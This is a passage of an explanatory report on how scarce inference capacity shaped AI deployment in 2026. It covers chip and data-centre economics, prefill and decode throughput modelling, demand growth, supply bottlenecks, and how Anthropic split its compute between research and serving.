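# Inference Capacity Scarcity: How Serving Limits Affect AI Deployment and Policy

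## What running a model uses, and who holds the capacity

Inference is the running of a trained AI model to produce output, such as a chatbot's answer or computer code. It takes time on specialised chips, which need electricity, cooling and a building, so there is a limit to how much a provider can deliver at once. This limit is the provider's serving capacity, which engineers measure in tokens (short pieces of text) per second. In the spring of 2026 several leading providers reached their limits and began to restrict what their customers could do. Governments also have an interest in serving capacity, because whoever controls the chips has some control over how widely AI runs.

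### Tokens, training and inference

A token is often a whole word, and sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. Models take in text as tokens and produce it one token at a time, and providers charge by the token for both input and output.

A developer trains a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interview with the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim. The developer pays for a training run once. Inference, which is running the trained model, costs far less per use, but the expense continues for as long as people use the model and grows with use.

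It is more useful to divide computing capacity into research compute, the chips a developer uses for training and experiments, and serving compute, the chips that answer users. Heim thinks training against inference is not quite the right split, because developers also spend a lot of computation testing ideas. The same chip can often do either job. OpenAI divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and serving, based on figures in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. So a provider that turns customers away may well have plenty of chips assigned to other work.

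### The chip and the building around it

An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the computation a model needs. The leading examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, and a single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven. Analysts usually measure a mix of different chips in "H100-equivalents", based on how many basic operations per second each chip can theoretically do. This measure ignores memory, which matters a great deal for inference, but no better common unit is in wide use.

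A data centre houses the chips and supplies them with power, cooling and fast connections. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site will cost $32 billion and need enough electricity to serve the population of Seattle, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI puts the combined power capacity of 99 major sites at 20.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. On average such sites draw only 60–80% of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so they do less work than a count of their installed chips would suggest.

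### One request, from prompt to chip and back

Requests to Claude, Anthropic's model, can come through Anthropic's own API (the interface other software uses to reach the model) or through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, Nvidia and TPU chips, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

Software turns the prompt into tokens, and a router picks a group of servers that already hold a copy of the right model in memory. The chips in those servers process the whole prompt, including the file, and compute which tokens are likely to come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next token. A reply of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand rounds. Software converts the tokens back into words and sends them to the programmer, usually before the reply is finished. The same chips work on other people's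 requests at the same time. The number of requests that can share a chip depends on its memory and speed.

Users notice the routing step mainly when it fails. In August 2025, a routing fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour, and a separate fault on the TPU servers corrupted output during token generation (InfoQ, 2025). Users could tell only that Claude had got worse, in a confusing variety of ways.

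Providers also consider cost when choosing which model and hardware to use. ChatGPT's default mode picks between a model that thinks for a long time and one that answers at once, so a question about the weather doesn't have to use the expensive model. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns each kind of work to a type of chip and a cloud company, partly to keep costs down. If the programmer gives the job to an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, the whole loop runs again at each step, typically with a longer text each time.

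### Why extra use costs extra money

Most software costs little to run for each additional user. Heim gives the example of Google Workspace, where a flat monthly fee works because a heavy user costs Google little more than a light one. With AI, a customer who uses the model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. If ten times as many people each used it ten times as much, the provider would need close to a hundred times the computing power.

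The proportion holds for a busy fleet but less well for a single request, because a chip with spare capacity can serve another user for little more than the cost of the electricity. But inference demand peaks when people are awake, and the provider needs enough chips to meet that peak.

Flat subscriptions break down under these conditions, as they visibly did in late March 2026. Some of Claude's heaviest users posted screenshots showing that they had reached a five-hour usage limit within 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their sessions would use up the limits faster at peak hours. Per-token pricing differs because a customer's bill rises with the load they create.

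Providers can still make money on the average token. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.28 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A provider in that position would want to serve more, but it can't get ten times the chips by next month.

### Who decides how much capacity exists, and who gets it

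Chip makers set the outer limit. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, and all but Huawei depend on one company, TSMC, to fabricate nearly all of them, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC combines the processors with high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type of memory that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The most advanced lithography machines in this chain come from a single Dutch firm, ASML. These companies have reason to be wary of expanding on a promise. Heim's view is that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built factories without customers and failed to keep them about 80% busy, so it treats the grandest requests with suspicion. (TSMC did announce in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion. Customers still asked for more.)

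Cloud companies buy most of the chips and rent out time on them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. Of these, Meta has no cloud business and uses its chips itself. A cloud company can rent out its chips, give them to its own AI lab, or use them to run products such as ad recommendations. It is unclear which use is largest, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

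Model developers mostly rent their hardware, sometimes from competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. In its October 2026 prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own computing needs first. All three have also invested in Anthropic and buy its products. SpaceX, which also develops models, rents an entire data centre to Anthropic.

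Developers also have to order capacity years before they know how much they will need. Anthropic has committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on compute and infrastructure, Forlini reports. Its customers have committed to much less, and many of their contracts let them cut usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn points out. Nobody can forecast demand well enough to avoid both paying for idle chips and turning people away, so some alternation between shortage and glut is to be expected even if every company behaves sensibly.

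Businesses that build on the models create much of the demand. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage. Most don't control capacity and must accept the limits and prices the provider sets, although some start-ups rent servers directly.

Governments can move chips from one group of buyers to another. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. In late 2026 a new US export-control order also created a short-term surplus of chips in America, which helped push down multi-year rental prices for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips by 30–40% within weeks. These figures come from the technology news outlet The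 Information, as cited by the Chinese financial newswire 财联社 in *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026).

### How much the leading developers use

The companies that most people associate with AI use less of the world's AI compute than one might guess. Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
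| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world total is less certain, because buyers take weeks or months to install chips after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) starts from roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of those were running and the five developers used 38% of the world's working AI compute. If it takes two, about 12 million were running and the share was 51%. In May, Epoch AI said that OpenAI alone used 10–15% and that the five together probably used less than half. Less than half still seems more likely, but not by a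 wide margin.

Serving takes only part of this. If OpenAI gave half of its December fleet to users, as it did on average over the year, its own products ran on roughly 5–7% of the world's AI compute. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that might equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may be unable to move such capacity to research. The rest of the world's chips run recommendation systems, image and video models, open-weight models (which anyone with enough chips can run, because their parameters are published), and much else. A leading developer can therefore be severely short of capacity while most of the world's AI chips are busy with other companies' work. It can bid for those chips, but many are under contract or belong to its rivals.

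These figures are a year old. Anthropic and OpenAI were both growing faster than the industry when Epoch AI made its May estimate, so their share has probably risen.

### What it means for capacity to be the binding constraint

A binding constraint is a limit that, if eased slightly, would make the outcome larger or bring it sooner. If a bakery with two ovens has a queue every morning, oven space is the binding constraint, because a third oven would let it sell more bread. If the queue disappears on a wet Monday and half the loaves go stale, a third oven would add nothing, because the bakery is now short of customers.

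The AI industry seems to have had both a shortage and a surplus of compute in 2026. In April, the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even with record spending, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). By late November, sellers faced "a sudden overhang of supply", according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. In early December, brokers said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload rented servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

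The glut affected only some kinds of compute. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, while Elon Musk, who runs the company, said that prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. The export order was one cause of the surplus. Another, 财联社 reports, was that AI companies wanted fewer chips because financing had become more expensive and data centre construction had hit bottlenecks. A claim that compute is scarce can therefore be checked only if it specifies the date, the kind of compute and the buyer.

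People often treat three questions about scarcity as one. The first is whether capacity is short, and if so, for whom and in which month. The second is whether the shortage slows the release of new models and the spread of their use. It might not, since a provider short of chips could still release on schedule by giving each user less. The third is whether governments can use serving capacity as a policy tool, by restricting chips, access or total computation, and then check that companies comply. When demand is low, a legal limit on capacity has no effect unless it is set below that demand.

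## How chips turn into tokens per second

The number of tokens per second a chip produces depends on the model, the length of the text each user sends, the number of users it serves at once, and the speed each user expects. By one estimate, the same chips produce about forty times as much output when prompts are fairly short as when they are very long. Correct figures for the capacity of the same hardware can therefore differ widely.

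### Prefill and decode

Chips handle a request in two stages. They process the whole prompt in prefill, then generate the reply one token at a time in decode.

During prefill, the chips compute keys and values for each token of the prompt, which are numbers that later tokens use to refer back to it. The chips keep these in memory as the KV cache so that they don't have to process the whole text again for every new token. Because all the prompt's tokens are available from the start, a chip can load part of the model's parameters once and apply it to thousands of tokens in parallel. Loading from memory is therefore fast enough that the chip's arithmetic speed determines how long prefill takes.

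Decode produces tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. For every token, the chips read the model's parameters out of high-bandwidth memory again. They do only about two operations per byte they read, according to *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026), so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second, usually limits decode speed.

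*Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, which take up 14 gigabytes. The model runs on an Nvidia A100, an older chip whose memory delivers 2,039 gigabytes per second. The chip has to read all the parameters to generate each token, which takes about 7 milliseconds, so a lone user gets at most about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic units could produce roughly 10,000 tokens per second.

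### Batching

A provider closes most of that gap by using each read of the parameters to serve many users. Once the parameters have reached the processor, the chip can compute the next token for each of a hundred conversations almost as quickly as for one. A batch is a group of requests that the chips process together, and the batch size is the number of requests in it.

Each conversation in a batch still has its own KV cache, and the chips must read all of it for every new token. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), memory bandwidth limits the part of decode that uses the cache, however large the batch becomes. The rest of decode benefits from batching, so decode as a whole can be limited by arithmetic instead when the batch is very large, as simulations in *SPAD* (2025) show. In the same simulations, memory bandwidth limits prefill for very short or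 very long prompts. The usual rule that arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode holds for ordinary batch sizes and prompt lengths.

### One model on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies these ideas to Kimi K2.6 running on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that can do 720 quadrillion low-precision operations per second and read 576 terabytes per second from memory. Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back.

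Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning each token uses only a small share of the parameters (about 32 billion). Different tokens use different parameters, so the chips read nearly all of them when processing a large batch.

Epoch AI then works out how long the rack spends on arithmetic and how long on moving data, for a batch of B users:

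| Stage | Arithmetic (ms) | Moving data (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B | about 1 |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |
| Both | 1.5 × B | 869 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 is the number of milliseconds the rack spends reading the parameters. Reading 500 gigabytes at 576 terabytes per second takes 0.868 milliseconds, and the rack does this once for each of the 1,000 output tokens, whether it has one user or a thousand. The 0.5 × B is the time spent reading the users' caches, which are about 280 megabytes each. For the prefill figure, two operations for each of 32 billion parameters, over 8,000 tokens, take 0.7 milliseconds at the rack's top speed, and attention (the step in which tokens refer back to earlier ones) accounts for the rest.

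If the rack finished all the prefill before it started to decode, the times would add up to 868 + 1.5 × B. But the memory is nearly idle during prefill and the arithmetic units are nearly idle during decode. With a technique called chunked prefill, the serving software cuts each new prompt into pieces and processes a piece alongside each round of decode for the users it already has. The two kinds of work then overlap, and the time for a full cycle is roughly whichever total is longer:

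cycle time ≈ max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

Each cycle produces 1,000 tokens per user, so the rack's throughput is 1,000 × B divided by the cycle time.

| Users (B) | Arithmetic (ms) | Moving data (ms) | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,738 | 2,607 | 1,738 | 667,000 | 380 |

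With 100 users, the rack spends nearly all its time moving data and uses its arithmetic units only 16% of the time. Going from 100 users to 869 multiplies total output by about six and costs each user less than a third of their speed, which is a very good trade for a provider with a queue. At 869 users the two totals are equal. Beyond that point throughput stops rising, and each extra user just slows down everyone else. (The article gives 0.3 rather than 0.5 milliseconds for decode arithmetic at one point. With 0.3, the crossover would be nearer 1,090 users and the ceiling about 770,000 tokens per second.)

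### Guessing ahead

Chunked prefill uses idle arithmetic units to process other users' prompts. Speculative decoding uses them to reduce how often the chips must read the parameters. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in a single pass. The large model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and continues from there. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) explains that the rule for accepting tokens leaves the output statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone.

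The gain from speculative decoding depends on how often the guesses are right. Erdil found acceptance rates of 70–90% for pairs of models in the Llama family. At 80%, a run of four guesses averages about three tokens per pass, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate that good implementations triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size. The gain for the whole job is roughly 1.6 to 2 times, because guessing ahead doesn't speed up prefill. It also doesn't raise throughput once arithmetic is the limit, since checking the guesses doesn't reduce the arithmetic, but it lets the rack reach its maximum throughput with fewer users.

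### From theory to real racks

Real chips don't reach the speeds on their specification sheets. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 runs of Kimi K2.5 from a public benchmark by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. K2.5 seems to share K2.6's architecture. In the best fit, chips achieved 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The 30% is low partly because it also covers the time spent exchanging data between chips, which Epoch AI's model leaves out. These corrections reduce the estimate for a GB200 rack, with both techniques in use, from 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. Most of the reduction comes from the lower arithmetic speed, because that is what limits a full rack's output.

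The corrections also move the crossover, so the figure of 869 users applies only to an ideal rack and is unsuitable for planning. Putting 65% and 30% into the formula, and ignoring the fixed delay, raises the crossover to about 4,500 users. A threefold gain from speculative decoding brings it back down to around 550.

Epoch AI's figure of 400,000 output tokens per second for a 72-chip rack looks somewhat high against direct measurements. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports an April 2026 test, at almost the same prompt and reply lengths, in which throughput levelled off at about 12,600 tokens per second per chip. That appears to count input as well as output, and output is only a ninth of the total. If so, a 72-chip rack would deliver roughly 100,000 output tokens per second, a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The test didn't use speculative decoding, which might raise output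 to 160,000–200,000, still only about half of Epoch AI's figure. Some of the remaining gap may have closed since, because serving software improves quickly. For example, vLLM (2026) reports that vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, raised throughput by up to 93% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, another open-weight model, by limiting how much of a long prompt the chips process in one round, though users with long prompts wait longer for the first word.

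### Why context length matters most

By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million chips of the GB200 and GB300 types, or 48,000 racks. Epoch AI estimates what they could deliver together if every one of them served Kimi K2.6. The last two columns follow from its figures:

| Input per request (tokens) | Output tokens per second, all racks | Output per rack | Input and output together, all racks |
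|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 65 billion |

The shortest setting resembles general use, 25,000 tokens is about average for a coding agent's request, and long coding sessions easily exceed 128,000. Divided evenly among everyone on Earth, the range would be 150,000 to 7 million tokens per person per month.

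From the top row to the bottom, output falls by a factor of 40, mostly because the chips must process sixteen times as much input to generate the same 1,000 tokens. Combined input and output throughput falls by less than a factor of three. That remaining loss comes largely from attention. Each token refers back to all the tokens before it, so the total arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the length. In the ideal model, a rack runs out of arithmetic capacity at 130 users when prompts are 25,000 tokens long, compared with 869 users at 8,000 tokens.

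Long contexts also slow decode, and how much depends on the model's design. Erdil uses the example of Mistral Large 2, which has a fairly conventional form of attention and a cache of about 360 kilobytes per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, the chips must read 36 gigabytes of cache per user for every token they write. Once the batch has more than seven users, this exceeds each user's share of the parameter reads, and larger batches don't reduce it. At $2 an hour for an Nvidia H100, the cache reads alone would cost about $6 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token, which requires extra arithmetic, and Kimi K2.6 uses the same method.

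The 500 million figure is probably too low for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent resends almost the same text at each step, with the latest result added to the end. If the KV cache from the previous step is still in memory, the chips can skip nearly all the prefill. vLLM describes coding sessions in which the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output, and the chips could reuse the cache for more than 96% of the input. That leaves fewer than 6,000 new tokens to process, so capacity may be several times higher for traffic like this.

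To get the saving, a provider needs room to store the caches. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 5 gigabytes for a session of 142,000 tokens, so a GB200 rack can hold about 2,600 such sessions alongside the model. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, tested cache storage with DeepSeek V4 Pro by replaying recorded coding sessions. On a server of Nvidia B200 chips running 196 sessions, 73% of the cached text was still in fast memory, and the server fetched nearly 20% from slower memory. A server of B300 chips, which have 50% more memory, ran 384 sessions and kept 91% in fast memory. The amount of memory therefore matters for agents, as well as its speed.

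### Speed for one user or output for all

A provider can also choose to serve fewer people faster. SemiAnalysis measured this on GB200 racks, as shown in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — B300 vs GB200 NVL72*, again apparently counting input and output together:

| Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Throughput per chip (tokens per second) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
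| 62 | 9,455 | $0.055 |
| 99 | 1,548 | $0.33 |
| 136 | 837 | $0.62 |

Roughly doubling the speed for each user cuts total output to about an eleventh. The drop is much larger than the simple formula suggests because the formula ignores the fixed delays in starting each computation step and passing data between chips. Those delays hardly matter with many users, but they take up most of the time when a few users want very fast replies. Based on memory bandwidth alone, an eight-chip B200 server could give a single user of GLM-5, another Chinese open-weight model, about 3,000 tokens per second. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, software written for this purpose reached 500 while serving only one request at a time.

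Epoch AI sets a floor of 35 tokens per second for each user, which is close to what several leading models delivered in spring 2026. A provider that sells faster service at a premium gives up some total output. If capacity is short, it therefore serves fewer customers than it could have with the same chips.

### Model size

The number of parameters each token uses determines the arithmetic, while the total number determines how much the chips must hold and read. If Kimi K2.6 used twice as many parameters per token with the same attention, the arithmetic per user in the ideal model would rise from 1.5 to about 2.3 milliseconds, and the ceiling would fall by about a third. Doubling the total instead would not change the ceiling, but it would double the 868 milliseconds of reading, so the rack would need far more users to reach the ceiling.

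For dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, Erdil finds that the top speed for one user is inversely proportional to the square root of the parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this rule predicts 135 for the 70 billion version and 56 for the 405 billion version, which is consistent with the speeds providers offered in 2024.

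Model size alone doesn't predict how many agent sessions a chip can serve. For each of three open-weight models, vLLM reports the best result that still gave users at least 50 tokens per second. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, served 256 sessions on 12 chips, or 21 per chip. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, served 48 sessions on 16 chips, or 3 per chip. MiniMax M3, with only 428 billion, served 12 per chip on a slightly different type of chip. Attention design and the state of the software explain at least part of the difference, and both are hard for an outsider to guess.

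This seriously complicates any estimate of how much capacity the leading companies have, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size or design of their models. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in because they put it in the same size range as Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models. Epoch AI reasons from prices. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, so it is probably a good deal larger if OpenAI earned a gross margin of 50% and Moonshot sold close to cost. Both estimates are guesses, but both suggest that the world's chips could serve fewer tokens from the best closed models than the Kimi K2.6 figures imply.

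Epoch AI's estimate also overstates capacity by assuming that every rack sold is installed and serving users at full load. But it leaves out Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and all the older Nvidia chips. The GB200 and GB300, the chips it does count, made up only about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

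## How fast capacity grows, and what holds it back

The world's stock of AI chips has grown a great deal since the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the chips' combined arithmetic speed rises about 3.4-fold a year and their combined memory bandwidth about 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower-growing of the two should limit how many tokens the chips can produce, and Epoch AI's modelling found little difference in growth between short and long prompts. So for a fixed model size and prompt length, the number of tokens the world could produce rises about 3.4-fold a year.

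Demand for tokens seems to rise about 10-fold a year, while capacity grows about 3.4-fold. If both rates hold, demand relative to capacity will grow about 2.9-fold each year and more than eightfold over two years. The capacity estimate is based on counts of chips sold, which are fairly solid, but the demand estimate is based on much weaker proxies.

### What the demand figures measure

Google said in spring 2026 that it was serving 1.2 billion tokens per second, and its total had grown about 10-fold in a year. The figure probably includes input as well as output, and many of the tokens probably come from the short summaries above search results. If a small model writes those summaries, each token takes a fraction of the computation that a coding agent's token needs.

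The newsletter Exponential View estimates the total across all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second, also growing about 10-fold a year. The coverage is better, but nobody knows how the total divides between large and small models or between short and long prompts.

OpenAI's API traffic rose from 6 billion tokens per minute in October 2025 to 15 billion at the end of March 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. That is equivalent to six- to nine-fold growth a year, depending on whether the interval was closer to six months or five. The traffic figures exclude ChatGPT and cover the months when coding agents took off, so the period may not be typical.

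Epoch AI also asks how many tokens software engineers would use if they all worked like the heaviest users. Some Apple engineers are reportedly allowed to spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. There are about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily. If daily users matched Meta's average or Apple's limit, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The top of that range is eight times what the world's Blackwell chips could produce with very long prompts. Because $300 is a spending limit at one rich company, the top of the range is closer to a ceiling on present demand than an estimate of it.

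Google, Exponential View and OpenAI all count delivered tokens, which can't exceed what providers have the capacity to serve. If deliveries rose 10-fold while capacity at fixed model size rose 3.4-fold, providers must have made up the 2.9-fold difference by using idle chips, smaller models, stored caches and better software. That figure is therefore closer to the rate at which providers have had to economise on each token than to a measure of unmet demand.

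The levels also look less alarming than the growth rates. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could process about 156 billion tokens per second, input and output together. That is about 30 times Exponential View's total, and if the ratio shrank 2.9-fold a year, it would take about three years to reach one. Even if that capacity figure is a few times too high, a worldwide lack of chips can't have caused the spring shortage. A few developers ran short of the chips available to them for large models and long prompts.

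### From the chip factory to a working server

Capacity grows when the industry makes more chips and when each chip does more. JPMorgan estimated in June that AI chip shipments would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027 (quoted by Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Those are increases of 61% and 43%, far short of the 3.4-fold annual trend. Epoch AI puts total sales through the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. To stay on trend from that base, the average chip shipped would have to equal about three H100s in 2026 and about seven in 2027. This comparison is rough because JPMorgan and Epoch AI may not count the same chips, but the trend looks much harder to sustain in 2027 than in 2026.

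**Fabrication** limits the number of chips. Nvidia indicated in August that its 2027 production could fall about $100 billion short of what customers need, according to Martin's *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026). That is slightly more than Nvidia's revenue in one recent quarter, $96.2 billion. Martin adds that Nvidia has made the shortage worse by using its own money to help AI developers buy chips. Expansion is slow partly because makers of memory and lithography equipment already have orders filling all of 2027 in some product lines, and some later years too, according to ServerNews' *Основные облачные вычислительные мощности Amazon забронированы на весь 2027 год* (2026). A chip maker that orders such a machine now might not receive it until 2028.

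**Memory** was already short at the start of 2026. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, first-quarter contract prices were on track to reach about four times their year-earlier level for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5. The companies that make these types of memory for ordinary processors, phones and computers also make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, so the two products compete for factory space. The price rise also reduced capacity indirectly. Server makers raised their prices by much more than their costs had risen, which lowered the expected return on new clusters and led some cloud companies to delay or abandon them.

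Packaging, the joining of processor and memory, was a growing bottleneck by June, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026). Extra processors can't be used until a factory packages them.

**Power** takes longer to add than servers do. In April, J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, told the Wall Street Journal that buyers had already taken all the power available through 2026. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* that Amazon planned to double its power capacity by the end of 2027. Even if the doubling began that month, Amazon's power capacity would grow only about 1.6-fold a year. If computing capacity grew 3.4-fold, the rest of the growth would have to come from chips that do more work per watt.

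Kardwell also complained about construction and long waits for hardware. In April, SemiAnalysis put the wait for a new Blackwell cluster at two to three months, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A company with nowhere to install chips stops ordering them, so a construction delay can be mistaken for a surplus of chips. 财联社 lists construction among the reasons that demand for Nvidia's chips cooled in November.

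**Finance** connects all of these, because many cloud companies borrow to buy chips. A four- or five-year contract with an AI developer lets a cloud company borrow for the same length of time, so falling rents pose little risk to the company or its lender. SemiAnalysis describes such deals as covering 50 megawatts or more, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Sometimes a large cloud company with good credit rents the cluster and sublets it to the developer, which lowers the cost of the loan. The Decoder reports that CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers instead of one-year contracts.

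Spending more doesn't quickly remove the physical limits. Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for 2026 and still expected not to meet demand, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026).

### Ordering capacity before demand is known

Because developers order capacity years ahead, a wrong forecast can be very expensive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, and that the purchase would bankrupt the company if demand fell short, Axios reported in April. He has signalled that he would rather lose some customers in the short term than buy too much.

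On profit margins alone, this looks too cautious. Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving for each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. If an extra unit of capacity costs 15 cents, and earns a dollar if customers use it and nothing if they don't, it pays for itself on average as long as the chance of its being used is above 15%. A company that cared only about average profit would then build enough capacity for a level of demand that it had a 15% chance of seeing.

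But that calculation assumes a company can buy capacity six months at a time. The commitments of up to $567 billion that Forlini reports equal about 17 years of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in cash. Over any one year, a missed sale still loses more than an idle chip costs. But the commitments run for many years, so after a collapse in demand Anthropic could owe far more for idle chips than it has in cash. So it makes sense to stop well short of the 15% point. How far short depends on how likely such a collapse is, which nobody can estimate with much confidence.

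Demand in 2026 was hard to forecast in either direction. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February and over $30 billion by April. A buyer who had planned in December for sales to triple over 2026 would have run out of capacity by spring. In Mowshowitz's reading, growth then slowed in the third quarter.

Buying late is also risky, because rivals may already have taken the best hardware. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis warned in April that Anthropic might have to settle for lower-quality compute as OpenAI secured the premium supply. By June Anthropic was renting Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre, for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its others because of delays and mismatched chips, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026).

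### Research compute and the developer's choice

Lennart Heim cited reports in the Scientific American interview that about 60% of compute goes to research. Anthropic's prospectus now allows a better estimate for one company. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent $2.4 billion of that, or 27%, on serving customers. Most of the total went to research and development, according to Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Shares of chips could differ somewhat from these shares of spending.

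So Anthropic's users hit a limit that Anthropic had partly chosen. If serving gets 27% of the compute, moving 10% of the total from research to serving would raise serving capacity by 37%. Some of that shift might slow research only slightly, because users need the chips mainly at peak hours. Axios reports that Anthropic already schedules its training around those hours to save money.

Moving every research chip to users, however, would have multiplied serving capacity by less than four. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled between December and April, so the added capacity would have covered only a few months of growth. The move would also have stopped work on the next model. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to help build better AI, which takes research compute. A developer that believes this will leave some customers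 waiting even when it has chips that could serve them.

### Rents in 2026

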